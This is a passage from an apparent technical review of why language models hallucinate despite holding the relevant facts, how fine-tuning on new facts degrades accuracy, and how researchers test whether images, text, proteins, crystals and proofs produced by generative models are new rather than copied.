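| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

Yeom and colleagues' numbers support a weaker conclusion than their claim that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". In about 80% of commitment failures, the model got the first token right and the rest wrong, as when it writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". The last column excludes these cases.

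Even when the first token is wrong, a probability of 0.2 or 0.3 on the right answer is closer to uncertainty than to knowledge. Suppose a model narrows a question down to two answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it is calibrated, the more likely answer is wrong 30% of the time, and each of those errors counts as a commitment failure. Larger models can probably narrow down more questions like this, so the share of commitment failures would rise with size even if nothing went wrong when they chose an answer. The measured totals were fairly well calibrated.

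Large models also make few of their errors because probability is split between different forms of an answer. When the researchers grouped the forms before choosing, they corrected only about 2% of the wrong first tokens in the two largest instruction-tuned models, and about 6% in their base models.

Instruction tuning has a clearer effect. It seems to make large models more confident in their wrong answers. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.3 in most base models. Commitment failures were already present before tuning, making up 42% of errors in the largest Qwen base model and 40% in the largest Llama base model.

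The paper contradicts itself on longer answers. Its main text reports that when Qwen3.5 9B answered wrongly in full sentences, the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the crucial token, but an appendix on the same kind of experiment puts this probability near zero.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

A stronger test is to ask for the relevant facts separately. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions. Each gives a description that fits two similar scientists, plus a decisive fact that rules one of them out. In a simple illustration, the model is told that a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

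| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Share of errors with both facts right, less reasoning | Share of errors with both facts right, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, therefore, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Knowledge still mattered, since Claude with less reasoning was wrong on 19% of the questions for which it had both facts right and on 40% of the others. Extra reasoning gave Claude and DeepSeek no new information but greatly reduced their errors, which also suggests that they had often failed to use facts they could recall. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations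 made no errors.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in the training data. In their theory, the ratio of the tempting answer's probability to the right answer's depends on how often each association occurs there. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They could not measure the training frequencies. Every model also made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts a simple version of the theory. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations are more specific, for example between a person and an award.

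In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt contains all the information the model needs. The questions resemble a well-known puzzle that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although people would usually walk such a short distance. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

The experiments show that a model can make errors even when it has the relevant knowledge, but they do not show that it registers those errors internally. Hu and colleagues applied three activation-based detectors to Llama 3.1 8B's answers about scientists and obtained AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. A signal that detects unfamiliar names would probably not help much here, since the model may know both names well.

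### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can change both what a model can recall and what it does when it cannot recall a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it less accurate on others in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on mixtures of known and unknown facts, counting a fact as unknown if the model had never given it in 170 attempts beforehand.

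The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell, approximately following

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown examples it has learned, as shares of the whole training set, and accuracy is in per cent. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 points. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end of training. Stopping early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown examples.

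Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to give answers without any basis in what it knew. Later experiments point to a different cause for many of these errors. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and measured its accuracy on other facts that it had reliably known beforehand. Accuracy reached 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

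Kaplan and colleagues then varied the names in invented facts. When the model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even when there were a million of them. The codes should also have caused errors if the model had been learning to answer without knowledge or running out of storage. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose names have similar internal representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding consistent with this, that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

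Accuracy fell by 2 points instead of about 15 when the loss included a term that penalises changes from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The model still learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

These errors involve forgotten facts, so they do not show how a model behaves on questions it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it reduces its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them, the distribution of answers with the lowest average loss. After training, it uses the same guess for other unfamiliar questions.

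To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answer to an unfamiliar question was B half the time and C half the time. A blind guess of 50% B and 50% C has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over all four options. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards this 50/50 guess. When the four answers were equally common among the unfamiliar training questions, its predictions moved towards an even spread instead.

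They also trained three versions of the model on trivia questions with the same form of loss.

| Answers in the training data | Behaviour on unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More abstentions |
| "I don't know" for the same number of random questions | No more abstentions than on familiar questions |

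The second model could apply "I don't know" to new questions only because something in its activations separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. The third model's training included just as many abstentions, but nothing in that training linked them to that signal. Kang and colleagues also found that, in reinforcement learning, the reward determined whether the model guessed or abstained. In ordinary fine-tuning, the formula for the loss favours neither response, so the training examples determine which one the model learns.

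## How can one tell that a generated sample is new?

We tell whether a sample is new by comparing it with the training set, rather than with the world, as we would to tell whether an answer is false. This comparison requires a rule for when two items count as the same. Exact equality is too strict for images, because saving a photograph as a JPEG slightly changes most of its pixels.

### Pixel distance

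*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, often cited under the name of co-author Nicholas Carlini) found copies of training images in Stable Diffusion's output and set an early standard for identifying them. It measured the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accepted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. For comparison, heavy JPEG compression changes an image by about 0.02 on this scale.

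They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. A memorised image comes out almost the same whatever the starting noise, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 images nearly matched one another. They confirmed 94 copies with the distance rule and raised the total to 109 by inspecting the images by eye. The figure of 50 that Gu and colleagues cite is the number of copies the method found before its first false alarm. The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so none of these numbers can be used to estimate how often Stable Diffusion copies training images in ordinary use.

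The same distance failed to identify copies among the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many others. A real copy was 0.07 from its original, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore compared the distance to the nearest training image with the average distance to the 50 nearest. This way, they found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million images generated by 16 small models.

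The one-third rule of Gu and colleagues is a simpler version of the same idea, since it compares only the nearest and second nearest training images. They credit the rule to Yoon and others, and describe one third as an empirical threshold that agrees with human judgement. Several later studies adopted the rule.

This test easily misses partial copies. Suppose a generated image reproduces part of a training image exactly, and the remaining share f of the picture is unrelated to the original. Its distance to the original is then about √f times its distance to an unrelated image. This ratio is below the threshold of one third only if f is below 1/9. A copied portrait with a new background over a quarter of the picture has a ratio of 0.5, so the test counts it as new.

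A slightly brighter copy does too. Adding 0.08 to every pixel of a perfect copy puts it 0.08 away from the training image it copies. If the second nearest training image was 0.2 away and has the same average brightness as the nearest, its distance grows to about 0.215, and the ratio of the two distances is 0.37.

The rule also fails when the training set contains duplicates. If the same photograph appears twice, an almost perfect copy is equally far from both, so the ratio is 1 and the rule doesn't flag it. Models copy duplicated images most readily, so the rule misses many of the most likely copies unless someone removes the duplicates first.

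### Learned copy detectors

Another approach is to train a network to recognise edited versions of the same image. The most widely used network, SSCD, turns each image into a list of numbers, which should be similar for edited versions of the same image. Marion and Wu count a generated image as a copy if the cosine similarity between its list and that of some training image exceeds 0.6. Other studies use thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7.

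In *LCMem*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) tested SSCD and many other detectors on faces and medical images. They applied strong blur, noise, rotation, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of new images.

| Detector | Edited copies caught | Other images of the same person caught |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 33.5% | 2.9% |
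| pHash, a fingerprint of the image's coarse structure | 56.9% | 0.9% |
| SSCD | 48.7% | 2.8% |
| LCMem, their own detector | 69.6% | 43.3% |

SSCD misses half of the edited copies, even though 99.6% of the time it rates an edited copy and its original as more similar than a pair of unrelated images. A real check compares each generated image with the whole training set, and the closest of 100,000 unrelated images can be quite similar to it. The threshold must be high enough to exclude these chance matches, and many edited copies then fall below it. A threshold chosen for one training set may therefore be too low for a larger one.

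No threshold can settle whether a sample differs enough from the training data, because that depends on why one is asking (see the last column of the table). When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait that was more than 0.3 from every training image. They did not count it as a copy, which is reasonable in a study of whether a model reproduces its training images, but someone worried about privacy might still object to the picture.

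Learned detectors also have trouble with partial copies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, show pairs of generated images that reproduce the same region of a training image and differ only outside it. In each pair, one image has an SSCD similarity above 0.5 and the other below. They also found that in the last step of generation, copied regions attend unusually strongly to the marker that ends the prompt, so a program can locate them without access to the training set.

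Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,500 images by hand in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* and likewise concluded that small differences can mislead SSCD. Their results suggest that the usual threshold of 0.5 is a bigger problem than the similarity score itself. SSCD's score ranked partial copies above new images 99.2% of the time, but the threshold classified only 66% of these images correctly.

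Their own method separates the foreground from the background and compares each in turn, since a copied person or artwork usually matters more than a copied backdrop. They found that a single prompt could yield copies of up to 17 different training images in 20 attempts. A test that compares each output only with the training image for that prompt would miss most of these copies.

### Why distribution distances miss copying

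Researchers usually judge an image model by comparing its output as a whole with a collection of real images. Two such measures are FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the two collections along many random directions. If a model copies its training images, we might expect its output to be closer to them than to unseen test images.

In Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10, however, the distances to the training set and the test set stayed almost equal throughout, even as SSCD detected more and more copies.

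The triangle inequality explains why. Call the generated images G, the training images T and the test images S. For any true distance d,

|d(G,T) − d(G,S)| ≤ d(T,S)

T and S are samples from the same source, so d(T,S) is small if both are large. If it is 0.1 and the generated images are 1.0 from the training set, they must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the test set. (FID is a squared distance, so the inequality applies to its square root.)

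A program that returns its training set T has a distance of 0 to T and 0.1 to the test set S. It therefore scores better than a model that draws new but slightly imperfect images, even when the comparison uses only the test set. Gu and colleagues likewise found that trained networks had close to their best FID while copying much of their training data. A good FID is evidence that samples resemble real images, but not that they are new.

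The gap between training and test losses reveals the change, but the test loss is a poor measure of how good the images look. Marion and Wu list finding a measure that captures both novelty and fidelity as an open problem.

### Traces of the training set without whole copies

A network can favour its training data without reproducing any image. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They measure it first by the relative gap between the denoising errors on unseen and training images:

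(error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

If the errors are 0.12 and 0.10, the gap is 20%. In EDM networks and their successor EDM2, the gap was wider with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It was widest at the middle noise levels, where Dodson and colleagues found that copying arises. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more classes also widened the gap, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that random labels cause copying.

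Kaiser and Kollmann then measured, at each step of generation, how similar the network's estimate of the finished image was to the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest unseen images of the same class. The estimates were more similar to the training images, and this bias towards training images increased with training time and network size. The increase as the same network trained for longer cannot be explained by the size of the reference sets, although a larger set does have closer neighbours by chance.

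The estimates also became more similar to unseen images over the same period, so they were improving as they moved closer to the training set. This does not show that any finished image was a copy. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the preference relates to copying or to leaks of private data.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, measured partial copying more directly. They used artificial grammars like those of Favero and colleagues, with 20,000 different training strings out of about 6.4 billion valid ones. Even a perfect model sometimes produces a piece of a training string by chance, so they corrected for this. If a share f of all valid pieces of some kind occurs in the training set, and a share p of the generated ones does, the estimated share of copying is

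λ = (p − f) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.30 and p = 0.44, λ is 0.2. The estimate rose above zero before whole copies appeared, so a test for whole copies would have detected no memorisation at that stage. The formula counts any excess of training pieces as copying, even if the excess arises because the model overuses common patterns.

### Common examples or isolated ones

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also asked which training examples a model copies first. They made some grammar rules more frequent than others, so some strings consisted mostly of common parts. Every training string occurred only once, yet the networks reproduced the strings with common parts earlier. Removing duplicate examples therefore does not put all examples at equal risk of being copied.

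They found the same order in a network trained on 10,000 CelebA faces. They estimated how typical each face was from the dataset's 40 labels, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". Typical faces reappeared earlier in training. For a period before copying became established, the network also drew common features too often. They call such output "slop".

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory, copying at a point depends on how many training examples lie nearby. If a small ball around the point contains a share p of the source's probability, about n·p of the n training examples will fall inside it. Suppose p is 1/10,000. With 1,000 training examples, the expected number in the ball is 0.1, so a single training example will dominate any sample generated there. With 100,000, the expected number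 is 10, and the model can interpolate between nearby examples.

They prove that the change is sudden when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The change was gradual in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and a single network produced both copies and new images. The farther a training image was from its ten nearest neighbours, the larger the share of generated images near it that counted as copies. Images of trucks and cars reappeared more often than those of aeroplanes and ships, whose blue backgrounds make them resemble one another. Portraits with hats in CelebA reappeared more often than those without.

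Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues record when an example first reappears, whereas Merger and Goldt record how often a trained network's outputs copy it. An example can also be both "common" and "isolated". A photograph of a truck in a busy street may contain only ordinary features and still be far, in pixels, from every other photograph.

The hats are harder to reconcile, since few people in CelebA wear one. Part of the disagreement may come from the one-third rule, under which an imperfect copy is more likely to count as a copy if the original is unlike the other training images. Suppose a generated image is 0.05 away from its original. If the second nearest training image is 0.2 away, the ratio is 0.25 and the generated image counts as a copy. If the second nearest is 0.12 away, the ratio is 0.42 and the generated image counts as new.

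Merger and Goldt ran the same measurement on unseen photographs, which shows that isolated training images attract few false alarms but does not rule out this effect on imperfect copies. The experiment on strings avoids the problem by counting only exact matches, though its data are artificial. In older results from Nasr and colleagues, Google's Imagen copied 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, none of which had duplicates, but Stable Diffusion copied none of its 10,000 most unusual ones.

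### Text

Tests for text usually check whether a sample's n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, also occur in the training corpus, so they require a model whose corpus is public. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applies this test to two such model families, OLMo and Pythia. Random words would do very well on this test, so the paper takes the harmonic mean of originality, the share of n-grams that are new, and a quality rating. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

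When the training corpus is secret, researchers can still compare a sample with a likely source. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), several GPT models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the models' training data. The researchers counted the runs of 8 and 13 words that each generated paper shared with the body of its original, excluding any that also appeared in the abstract.

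For comparison, they counted the runs it shared with an unrelated paper from the same collection. They found no sign that the models had reproduced the originals. The check compares each output with only one likely source, so it cannot rule out copying from elsewhere in the corpus.

N-gram tests are even easier to defeat than pixel tests. Replacing every eighth word of a copied page with a synonym removes every shared run of eight words. A more important problem for hallucination is that these tests count a sentence as new when a chatbot has invented the birthday in it, because that sentence is very probably absent from the corpus.

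*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) checks whether the information in a generated text appears in the pretraining corpus, even in different words. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares n-gram novelty with readers' judgements of whether an expression makes sense, suits its context and seems new. Neither approach tests whether a new statement is true.

### New results that experiments and proofs confirm

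In some fields, people can search databases to check whether a sample is new, and use an experiment or a proof to check whether it is correct.

In *Large language models generate functional protein sequences across diverse families*, Madani, Krause and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict the next amino acid in a protein and used it to design lysozymes, enzymes that break down the cell walls of bacteria. In the laboratory, some designs worked about as well as natural lysozymes. One working design shared at most 31.4% of its sequence with any known natural protein, so it was clearly not a copy.

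A database search can fail to establish whether a generated crystal is new. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model called MatterGen to propose a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen with a chosen stiffness. The compound they made had a measured stiffness within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that it was already known and was in the training data. In the laboratory sample, tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random over the same positions, while the generated crystal had separate, fixed positions for each element. Whether the two count as the same material depends on the matching rule, as it does for images.

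The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof establishes that a result is correct and a famous open problem has no known solution to copy. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

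The Jacobian conjecture states that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant, which measures how the first map stretches space at each point, is a constant other than zero. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

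These results are new and correct, but one cannot tell from them which part of the process produced them. The model's first attempt may have been right. Reinforcement learning may have made right attempts more likely. Or a search may have produced thousands of attempts, nearly all wrong, and a checker may have picked out the correct one. The published proof is the same in every case. A model that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 50,000.

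More is known about the enzymes and the crystal than about the mathematics. The protein model was trained by next-token prediction, including further training on lysozymes, and the researchers then selected which designs to test. No reinforcement learning was needed, so these enzymes are good evidence that a network trained by next-token prediction can produce valid new samples. MatterGen is a diffusion model that was further trained to generate materials with chosen properties, and its developers filtered the candidates by computed stability before trying to synthesize any.

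The public facts above establish who checked the unit distance proof, but not how many attempts came before it. Reinforcement learning probably contributed to both mathematical results, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use it to train their reasoning models. Tao's remark makes a blind search for the Jacobian counterexample very unlikely, but a search guided by the model that checked each candidate would fit the remark just as well.

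To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same problem to a model before and after reinforcement learning, allow both versions the same number of attempts, and publish the failures as well as the successes.
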